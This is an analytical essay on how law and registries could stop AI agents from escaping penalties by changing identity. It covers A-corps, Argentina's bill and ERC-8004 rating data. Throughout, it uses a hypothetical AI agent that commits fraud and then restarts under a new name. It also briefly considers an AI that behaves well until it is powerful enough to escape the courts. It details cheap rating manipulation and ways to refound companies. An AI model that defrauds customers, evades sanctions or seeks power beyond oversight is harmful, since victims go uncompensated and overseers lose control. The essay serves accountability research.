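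People find it hard to escape a bad record partly because they can't easily change their fingerprints or social ties. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, call this "identity friction" and argue that AI agents lack it. A sanctioned agent can potentially clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as business owners abandon an indebted firm and start a "phoenix company". Leibo and colleagues conclude that institutions must rebuild the friction artificially, and sketch two ways to do so.

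In the design that Leibo and colleagues call individualist, each agent has a permanent identifier that it can't transfer. A registrar checks the operator's identity documents and biometrics, verifies the agent's code, and may demand a stake. Companies that run large language models act as gatekeepers by refusing service to agents that lack valid credentials or appear on a sanctions list. These models are expensive to train and come from a few identifiable developers, so the gatekeepers are easier to supervise, but they can't control models that people have downloaded. After the laptop fraud, the registrar would revoke the agent's registration and take its stake. Other agents would have to refuse to deal with it or risk sanctions themselves. Leibo and colleagues compare this to medieval outlawry.

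A registrar also needs to tell a new agent from an old one under a new name. In this design, a new agent starts from default settings, carries nothing over from an earlier agent and has its own keys. The restarted laptop seller would fail this test if the registrar found the old memory. If the operator deleted that memory, the agent might pass, and the operator could then give it similar instructions again. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest barring sanctioned operators from creating new agents, or admitting those agents only on probation. Probation imposes newcomer dues only on known offenders, so it spares honest beginners, but it works only if the registrar knows who the operator is.

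In the other design, called relational, an agent's identity is its position among other agents. For example, an agent might be the one that X supervises, that works with Y and Z, and that belongs to a particular firm. The agents can otherwise be identical. An agent cannot legally trade without such a position, and to get one, it needs a supervisor that accepts a duty to monitor it. If the agent commits fraud, it faces the heaviest penalty, but its supervisor may also lose some capacity, and colleagues who should have been watching may go on probation.

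A copy of an agent doesn't inherit the original's position, so it still needs a supervisor to take it on. Suppose a supervisor loses 100 whenever one of its agents is caught committing fraud, and the system catches half of all frauds. If the supervisor thinks a restarted agent has an even chance of cheating, it expects to lose 25 and will want at least that much to take the agent on. For an agent with a 1% chance of cheating, it would want only 0.50. A supervisor can thus charge more for agents it considers riskier, which isn't possible with a uniform entry fee.

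The weakness is that a supervisor may not be independent. Douceur showed that an attacker with enough accepted names can vouch for as many more as it likes, and an operator that owns a supervisor could do the same. Each supervisor therefore needs a lot to lose, or an identified owner.

### A separate fund for each agent

For agents with a known owner, Leibo and colleagues draw on Roman law. A Roman slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, called a *peculium*, to do business on the owner's behalf. The owner was liable for what the slave did with the fund, but only up to its value. A "digital peculium" would be registered capital or insurance, similar to money in escrow, to cover damage an agent may cause.

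A fund like this lets an operator use an unpredictable agent without risking everything it owns, and customers can see how much they could recover. But if the fund only repays victims, fraud is still profitable whenever some cases go unproven. To deter fraud, the system has to take more from the fund than the victim lost, as with a deposit.

Some agents may have no owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law allows a court to arrest the ship and sell it to satisfy a claim. Unlike a ship, an agent can be copied, so seizing its software takes little from it if another copy exists. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts seize the agent's money and the registration that gives it the right to trade, which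 are harder to copy.

### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues also want AI agents to hold property that courts can take, but through a company. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and be sued. AIs would run it, and its human owners would have to disclose their ownership.

When the owner sets up an A-corp, an AI manager receives a private cryptographic key, and a public registry lists the matching public key. The manager can sign contracts and payments for the company and issue limited permissions to other AIs, for example to approve purchases of up to $100. A bank or customer checks each signature and permission against the registry before dealing with the AI.

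An AI's act legally counts as the company's if and only if the AI used valid credentials. The company can't defend itself by claiming that one of its AIs went too far, because no AI inside it has a legal identity of its own.

If the laptop seller had worked through an A-corp, the buyer could have sued the company even after the responsible instance had vanished. Restarting the agent would not help, since the new instance would either act for the same company or be unable to trade with anyone who checked credentials. A court would not have to decide whether the old and new instances were the same agent.

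### Why the AIs would have something to lose

The main argument for A-corps is that AIs need resources whatever their goals are. A warehouse agent needs stock, a research agent needs equipment, and both need computing power to run. If an A-corp holds these resources, a court can make the AIs' goals harder to reach by taking some of them. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to obey the law, even if it doesn't value obedience in itself.

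Arbel and colleagues expect the same pressure to sort AIs into coherent groups. If an AI manager gives broad powers to an AI with different goals, that AI may spend the company's money on something else or commit an offence that the company has to pay for. The manager will therefore share full control only with AIs whose goals it trusts, and give the rest narrow permissions. Companies that misjudge which AIs to trust will tend to run out of money. The survivors should behave like single agents with stable goals, without anyone having to examine the models to find out what those goals are.

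The argument holds only if AIs respond to the threat of legal penalties. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation that lets readers change the penalties and watch language models adjust. This is some evidence that they do, but a model that reacts sensibly to a penalty in a short simulation may not do so while running a business for months.

The AIs must also have goals that depend on the company's future. An agent whose only goal is to book one flight stops needing computing power once it has the ticket, so the prospect of a fine next year would not deter it.

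Finally, the AIs must be unable to get resources elsewhere. Customers might insist on A-corps for large contracts, but a pedestrian can't choose which self-driving car hits them, and a money launderer prefers a partner who doesn't ask where the money came from. Arbel and colleagues therefore think governments should eventually require AIs acting in public to register and businesses to check their credentials, as banks must check their customers. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the AI caused.

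### Objections to giving AIs companies

One objection is that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain. Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument depends only on behaviour. Even bacteria change course to avoid toxins, and a system that pursues a goal will generally avoid actions that make it harder to reach. This resolves the objection about feelings but leaves open how consistently today's agents weigh distant losses.

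A more serious worry is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to do as it likes, and that having a company would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, in ways that are harder to see. They add that an AI with a profitable company has more to lose by rebelling, and that other A-corps would want to defend the legal system they profit from. These replies are reasonable while courts can still confiscate the company's property. An AI that could put itself beyond the courts' reach could not be punished, and its property would then do more to help it than to restrain it.

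Critics also fear that A-corps would speed up a transfer of wealth and power from people to AIs. Arbel and colleagues respond that someone will receive the profits of automation anyway, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. But this assumes voters keep enough influence to impose the tax, which is part of what the critics doubt.

The most important objection for whitewashing is that criminals could evade penalties by switching identities. Arbel and colleagues also say they will reply to this objection, but their section of replies contains no reply to it.

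### Emptying one company and founding another

After the laptop fraud, the owner of an A-corp could pay out its money as a dividend, close it, register another company and copy the agent's files to it. The buyer would have a claim against a company with no money. The AIs would have the same memory and money as before and a new key, so the penalty would not affect them either.

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take all the assets and wind up the company, although they are discussing an owner who dislikes the AI's goals. In another footnote, they argue that AIs won't create a separate A-corp for every instance, because registering and funding each one costs money. That cost discourages setting up many companies at once, but a whitewasher needs only one at a time.

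Existing law offers some protection. Courts can make owners personally pay what their company owes ("piercing the veil") if they gave it too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud. An owner who ordered the fraud is liable even if the court doesn't pierce the veil. Creditors can also challenge transfers that a debtor makes to keep money from them. All these remedies require somebody to identify the owner and win a case, which is rarely worthwhile for a loss of 100.

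The table compares some stronger rules in a case where a fraud earns 100, the chance of proving it is one in two, and registering a company costs 50. In this case, customers value a new company with a clean record at 500, the same as the old one, and the owner always withdraws whatever money it can before a court acts.

| Rule | Owner's loss if somebody proves the fraud | Expected loss, against a gain of 100 |
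|---|---|---|
| No further safeguard | 50 | 25 |
| Minimum capital of 200 that the owner can withdraw | 50 | 25 |
| Minimum capital of 200 that an outsider holds until the deadline for claims | 250 | 125 |
| Disclosure of the owner, with customers refusing its later companies | 500 | 250 |
| The same disclosure, but a stand-in will own the next company for 20 | 70 | 35 |

Minimum capital therefore helps only if somebody else holds it, as with a deposit.

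Disclosure can deter more, and it doesn't exclude honest owners who lack capital. It would be a real change in the United States. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware and Wyoming let people form a limited liability company without naming its owners, and that federal ownership reporting currently exempts companies created in the US.

But disclosure is useful only if somebody links the companies that share an owner. Under the A-corp proposal, credentials need not reveal the owner to customers in ordinary dealings, though investigators could find out later. A customer who checked only the credentials of the refounded laptop business would see a valid company with no bad history. The registry could warn customers without publishing owners' names by marking any company whose owner had closed another one and left claims unpaid.

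The registrar would also have to detect people who are company owners in name only. Leibo and colleagues worry about a market in which poor people sell their credentials to AIs, and a market in nominal owners would defeat disclosure in the same way. Owners might also register abroad. Arbel and colleagues think governments could limit this by controlling access to computing power and to large markets such as the United States.

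An AI that commits fraud against its owner's wishes is in a weaker position than a dishonest owner, because every A-corp needs a human owner and the AI can't legally found another by itself. Unless it can pay someone to be the owner, it risks losing the only company it has. The proposal is therefore better suited to restraining disobedient AIs than to restraining their owners.

### Identifiers without a company

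Other schemes identify agents without giving them a company. *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 proposal by Alan Chan and co-authors, would assign identifiers to instances of AI systems. Arbel and colleagues say it could solve the thin problem but not the thick one. An instance's identifier could help an investigator trace the laptop fraud, but losing it would not hurt an operator that was going to start a new instance anyway.

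The technical standards now in use can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these standards and tools. The Model Context Protocol standardises how agents connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol covers communication between agents. SPIFFE and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID help systems identify and authenticate agents.

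Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person, with legal terms that software evaluates as the agent acts. Since the agent would not be a company, its owner could not escape a claim by moving money out of it. But companies are legal persons too, so the responsible party could be a company with no money.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) combine four kinds of evidence: a fingerprint of the agent's model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a signed delegation from a human. The first two are meant to catch an operator that secretly replaces the model behind a trusted name, but they are less useful when the same agent returns under a new name. Every honest agent running on the same model shares its fingerprint, and an operator with its own copy of the model can change the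 fingerprint by altering the model slightly.

Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, so defending against whitewashing depends almost entirely on the delegation. Their framework links the delegation to the identifiers that people already use online, which can be as simple as one made from a public key. If the human's identifier costs as little to create as the agent's, the operator can replace both.

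### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that would allow companies run entirely by AI agents. Article 14 would require such a company to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company's assets would be liable for harm its agents cause. This account comes from *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* on CLS Blue Sky Blog, where Arbel, Goldstein and Salib compare the bill with their own proposal. They object that the bill has no registry, keys or disclosure of the real owners, so a victim may not be able to tell which company's agent caused the harm. Those gaps would put an automated company in the first row of the table, where the owner can start again for the price of registration.

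Muñoz reported in June that the bill would replace a 1972 law and had drawn objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (*Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). Federico Sturzenegger, the minister responsible for deregulation, told the Senate there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). In August the government decided to amend the bill, mainly the part on automated companies (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026).

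A separate bill from the Cámara de Diputados, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, provides for automated companies, identification of their real owners, and rules on human responsibility. It also provides for company registration within 24 hours. An owner who closed one company on Monday could then have another on Tuesday, and the registrar would have one day to notice the connection. By comparison, vetting in American trucking can delay a returning owner by weeks.

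## What has happened in open markets where AI agents register themselves?

ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, already lets agents do business under a name without a new kind of company. Anyone can use it without showing a document or naming an owner. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025. It has run on Ethereum since January 2026 and is now available on more than twenty networks.

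The standard describes three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token, which points to a file describing what the agent does and where to reach it.
- The reputation registry stores ratings of agents.
- The validation registry is meant to store the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

### What a registration proves

Under the standard, an operator pays only the blockchain's transaction fee to register. In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) built a payment system for such markets, and a similar registration in that system would cost about 2.5 to 12.5 cents on Ethereum. An operator can also register many agents in one transaction.

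A registration proves that a certain file belongs to a certain token. It doesn't show who runs the agent and, according to Ethereum's specification, it can't guarantee that the agent's advertised abilities work or are safe.

The agent's number never changes, which makes it a persistent identifier, but the token is the same kind used for digital art, and its owner can sell it. Singh warns that a buyer gets the agent's reputation along with the token. If an honest operator could earn 500 with a well-rated identity, someone who plans to steal 1,000 with it in a day can outbid any honest buyer. Customers can look up past sales in the registry and ignore ratings from before the latest sale. But the registry would show no change of owner if the seller instead handed over the private key to the wallet that holds the token.

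Even the first owner of an agent token may not be the agent's operator. A wallet associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent tokens on the network Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Another platform, UniAgent, kept 1,243 in one shared contract. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first study of ERC-8004 across several blockchains, reports these figures.

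### Who had registered by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the files that the tokens and ratings pointed to, and recorded transaction fees and payments to agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
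| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median fee for posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

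Few of the more than 173,000 registered agents had a valid file that listed even one service. Xiong and colleagues call these services live in their summary, but their count is based on what the files declare, so the share that worked may be lower. ASPERN, a commercial data site, reports that it contacted 2,579 agent hosts and only 683 answered.

On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no file, and 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the registrations. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but two templates for trading agents accounted for 85% of the agents with a usable description.

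An empty registration may be harmless, since an operator can reserve a name before its agent is ready, but it could also be a spare identity for use after a ban. By May there was little sign that operators were using empty registrations as spares. Of the agents on Ethereum that received a file after registration, 92% got it within a day, so few operators were bringing old, empty names into use.

Registrations have grown since then, but later counts differ. Zhang and colleagues cite more than 550,000 by October 2026. ASPERN's undated page shows 941,317, of which 22% had a readable file.

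### What a false rating costs

The first draft of the *ERC-8004* standard (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) let customers rate an agent only if the agent had authorised them, so a dishonest agent could have authorised only friendly raters. The version now running lets anyone rate any agent, but blocks ratings from the addresses of the agent's owner and authorised operators. They can get around this by opening another wallet.

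The registry doesn't calculate an official score, but it offers a function that averages the ratings a customer selects. The registry also sets no rating scale. Some reviewers rate out of 5, others rate out of 100, and some use the field to report an agent's revenue in dollars. Because the registry accepts enormous numbers, one rating can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

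Capping ratings at 100 would make manipulation harder, though not by much. An agent with n ratings that average m can reach a target average t by adding

n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

ratings of 100. With 20 ratings averaging 80, it needs 20 more to reach 90. At the median fee these cost about 5 cents on Base and $1.10 on Ethereum. Among ratings that appear to use a 100-point scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the typical agent needed only one more to pass 90.

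Cheap fake ratings largely remove the threat of losing a good record. An operator that cheats under a name with 20 excellent ratings can register a new agent on Base and give it 20 more for 5 cents. If customers trust the raw average, V_good exceeds V_new by only about 5 cents. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents without assets put up their reputation as collateral. That collateral would be almost worthless here unless customers counted only ratings from reviewers they had reason to trust.

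False bad ratings are just as cheap. If a marketplace confiscated an agent's deposit whenever its average rating fell below some level, a competitor could spend less than a cent to make the agent lose its deposit.

Reviewers can attach proof that they paid the agent, but between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on the three blockchains had neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the type of transfer used by x402, a common system for payments between programs. This doesn't prove that their ratings were false, since some may have paid in another way or used a free service, but a customer has almost no way to tell whether a rating is genuine.

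The sums were also small. The median agent with traceable payments on Base had received 70 cents in total, 259 times the cost of a rating. This excludes money sent through shared wallets or escrow, but it suggests that few of these agents had yet handled enough money to attract a serious thief.

### How many reviewers were really separate?

To find reviewers who might be connected, Xiong and colleagues looked at who first sent each reviewer's wallet the currency it needed for transaction fees. They grouped wallets that got their first funds from the same address. They also followed chains, so if A funded B and B funded C, both B and C belonged to A's group. They applied the same rule across blockchains.

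The method flagged most reviewers on all three blockchains, though on BNB Smart Chain that means only about 45 of 76.

Shared funding suggests common control but doesn't prove it. The researchers excluded funding from smart contracts but not from ordinary wallets, which exchanges also use to pay out withdrawals. Two strangers who bought their first ether from the same exchange could be grouped together unless somebody recognised the exchange's wallet. A company that pays new users' first fees, or a person who sends a friend money, could create the same link. An operator that funds each wallet from a different source also escapes detection.

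The behavior of some groups is more convincing evidence. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder posted 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings there. Independent customers are unlikely to behave this way. But Xiong and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often the method is wrong about smaller groups.

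Coordinated reviewers may not be trying to make agents look good. The large group on BNB Smart Chain mostly gave scores of 70. For agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ratings lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A monitoring service that automatically rates agents from 20 wallets would also look coordinated, but the registry's average would still count its one opinion as 20.

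Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the combined influence of wallets with a common funder. That would help against careless operators, but others would start to fund their wallets separately. Honest users whose wallets were funded through the same exchange might also have to share a single vote. The researchers also want every rating to refer to a real payment or task, but an operator can meet that requirement by paying its own agent from another wallet. It loses only the fees and can reuse the rest of the money for the next rating.

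### A fresh start on another blockchain

An operator can leave bad ratings behind without taking a new name, because each blockchain keeps its own ratings. An agent with a bad record on Base can register on another network and start with no ratings. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the agents' scores on the two chains were practically unrelated.

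*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would let an agent link its registrations under one account. Penalties would stay with that account even if the owner later removed the link to the blockchain where the offence took place. This would stop an operator from keeping its good ratings while dropping the bad ones, but an operator could still escape its bad ratings by never linking its identities or by abandoning the whole account.

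### Has anyone put money behind the checks?

The validation registry is supposed to support stronger evidence than ratings. An agent asks a named validator to check a piece of work, for example by redoing it and comparing the results. The validator records a score from 0 to 100. Validators could post stakes to be forfeited for a false report, but the standard leaves those rules to others.

The validation registry was still missing from the official deployment at the latest report, more than seven months after the launch. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it only on test networks. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry on the three blockchains by 13 May. In September, Singh reported that the developers had withdrawn it for further work with specialists in secure hardware, which can prove what code an agent ran.

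Some companies offer their own checks in the meantime. In a discussion thread about *ERC-8004*, a developer describes a system called AgentChain that already runs on Base:

1. The customer puts the payment in escrow, and the worker locks up collateral.
2. The worker returns a result, which anyone can challenge within a set time.
3. If somebody does, the two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement to a smaller part of the computation. Eleven rounds are enough to find one disputed step among four billion.
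4. The blockchain checks that step. The loser forfeits its money, and the winner collects it.

This is much closer to a deposit against misconduct than the validation registry is, because the worker itself has something to lose. Such a procedure can show that a worker ran the agreed program correctly, but not that a laptop arrived or that a report was useful. The post gives no evidence of how much business the system handles.

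In the validation registry, the validator, not the agent, would put up the stake. An agent that did bad work would get a low score but keep its money, unless a marketplace also required a deposit from the agent. The agent's owner also chooses the validator, and could choose one that the owner runs. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, would replace the single validator with a network of them, because one validator may take a bribe or collude with the agent. Customers would still need a reason to believe that the validators were independent.

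### Paying only when the work is done

Escrow prevents some thefts without needing any record of the agent's past. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, which agents on Base use, a customer opens a job that names the provider and an expiry date, and may also name an evaluator to judge the result. The customer's payment goes to a shared contract, which pays the provider, minus platform and evaluator fees, if the job succeeds and refunds the customer if it fails or expires.

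A seller that takes an order for a laptop and never sends it therefore gains nothing. In the deterrence condition, g falls from 100 to zero, so it no longer matters whether the seller can return under a new name.

Escrow doesn't remove the risk, however. An evaluator may approve worthless work, either by mistake or because the seller controls the evaluator, or reject good work to help the customer. Escrow also covers only the price of the job. If an agent is offered 5 to sort a customer's files and can sell them to a competitor for 1,000, withholding the 5 will not deter it.

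Escrow also produces better evidence for ratings. On Base, 669 ratings included an identifier from an x402 payment, and 668 of these payments went through this protocol's escrow. But providers received the money at addresses that never matched the payment wallets in their ERC-8004 registrations, so someone who sees the payment still can't easily tell which registered agent earned it.

### Limiting what strangers can take

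AgentValve, a system by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much an operator can take. Agents extend trust to each other in amounts of money, called capacities. A customer can pay a stranger only if a chain of trust connects them and every link has enough unused capacity. The chain only determines whether the payment may go ahead, and the money goes straight to the seller.

In the paper's example, honest agents extend trust to an attacker through two links, each with a capacity of 10. The attacker creates four more identities and gives them as much trust among themselves as it likes, say 1,000 each. Every chain from an honest customer to any of these identities must cross one of the two links, so honest customers can have at most 20 at risk at once, whether the attacker runs five identities or 10,000.

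AgentValve has to keep several customers from relying on the same capacity. Suppose one customer pays 15 to one of the attacker's identities, and AgentValve reserves 10 on one link and 5 on the other. If a second customer then tries to pay 15 to another of those identities, AgentValve rejects the payment because only 5 of the capacity remains. Without the reservation, each payment would pass the check separately, and 30 would be at risk.

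What happens to the reserved capacity depends on the customer's verdict:

- If the customer is satisfied, the capacity becomes available again, and the customer also extends new trust to the seller equal to the payment.
- If the customer is neutral or says nothing before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again.
- If the customer complains, the reserved capacity is gone for good.

After a complaint about the payment of 15, the attacker keeps the money, but all its identities together can take only 5 more. This limit holds without anyone having to work out which identities the attacker runs. But honest agents along the chain also lose the same amount of capacity between themselves.

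#### How an attacker can raise the limit

Payments between an attacker's own identities don't increase the trust that honest agents extend to it. Before it can steal another 100, it must buy that capacity or do work worth 100 that honest customers approve. An operator that has completed 999 small, honest jobs can steal about as much as it earned from them, but no more. This is much better than relying on ratings that cost less than a cent, but it doesn't deter a patient thief, because the honest work covers its own costs.

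The limit also doesn't cap total losses over time, because it applies only to a single moment. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a customer who discovers a fraud after the deadline can't remove the agent's capacity. An agent that writes subtly faulty code could therefore use the same capacity repeatedly. A longer deadline would catch more of these cases but tie up honest agents' capacity for longer.

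Buyers can also abuse the system by buying from honest sellers and then complaining, which destroys trust all along the chain. If chains can have up to ten links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most nine dollars of capacity between honest agents. The attacker keeps what it bought, or may get a refund, so its net cost could be much less than it paid.

#### What the tests showed

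The researchers tested a prototype on a local copy of Ethereum's software. For one set of tests, they built a trust network from real transfers between owners of registered agents, then added up to 10,000 false identities connected to the honest agents through fixed links. The amount at risk stayed the same under the prototype as false identities were added, but it grew 10,000-fold under two simple rules based on total ratings or total reported business.

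This result follows from the design, because the researchers held the trust from honest agents constant. It confirms that the software matches the proof, but it doesn't test how easily a clever attacker could win that trust.

A payment between agents with a direct link would cost about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. A payment through a chain of eight links would cost roughly $0.11 to $0.56. Direct links may be common, since 87% of the transfers in the data were between parties that had dealt with each other before. But even 4 cents is a lot for an agent whose customers have paid it 70 cents in total, so such small payments would need a cheaper network.

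#### What honest newcomers would face

AgentValve relies on a set of starting agents, called TrustRoots, to extend the first trust to newcomers, and its designers assume these agents are honest. A new seller can get capacity from a TrustRoot by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to that capacity. TrustRoots have limited budgets, so newcomers may have to wait. No central operator has to approve each payment, but choosing the TrustRoots matters about as much as choosing who issues identity credentials.

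The fee makes whitewashing unprofitable if customers report every theft in time. A thief that pays 20 for a capacity of 20 can steal 20 before it has to pay again. If customers report only half of its thefts in time, it can expect to steal twice before it loses the capacity, gaining 40 for a fee of 20.

An honest seller pays the same fee. If it keeps 5% of what customers pay, it needs 400 in sales to earn back 20. It may also have trouble finding customers. In the network built from real transfers, chains of trust connected fewer than 2% of all possible pairs of agents. Of 100 attempted payments between connected agents, AgentValve admitted at most 50, and 44 exceeded the network's capacity by any route. That network was optimistic, because the researchers assumed that every past transfer had satisfied the customer. In a simulated market of 8,192 agents that each trusted six others, all the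 payments could go through, but no such market exists yet.

A refundable deposit would cost the newcomer only the interest it would have earned, but somebody would have to limit how much business the deposit covers. AgentValve sets such a limit automatically.
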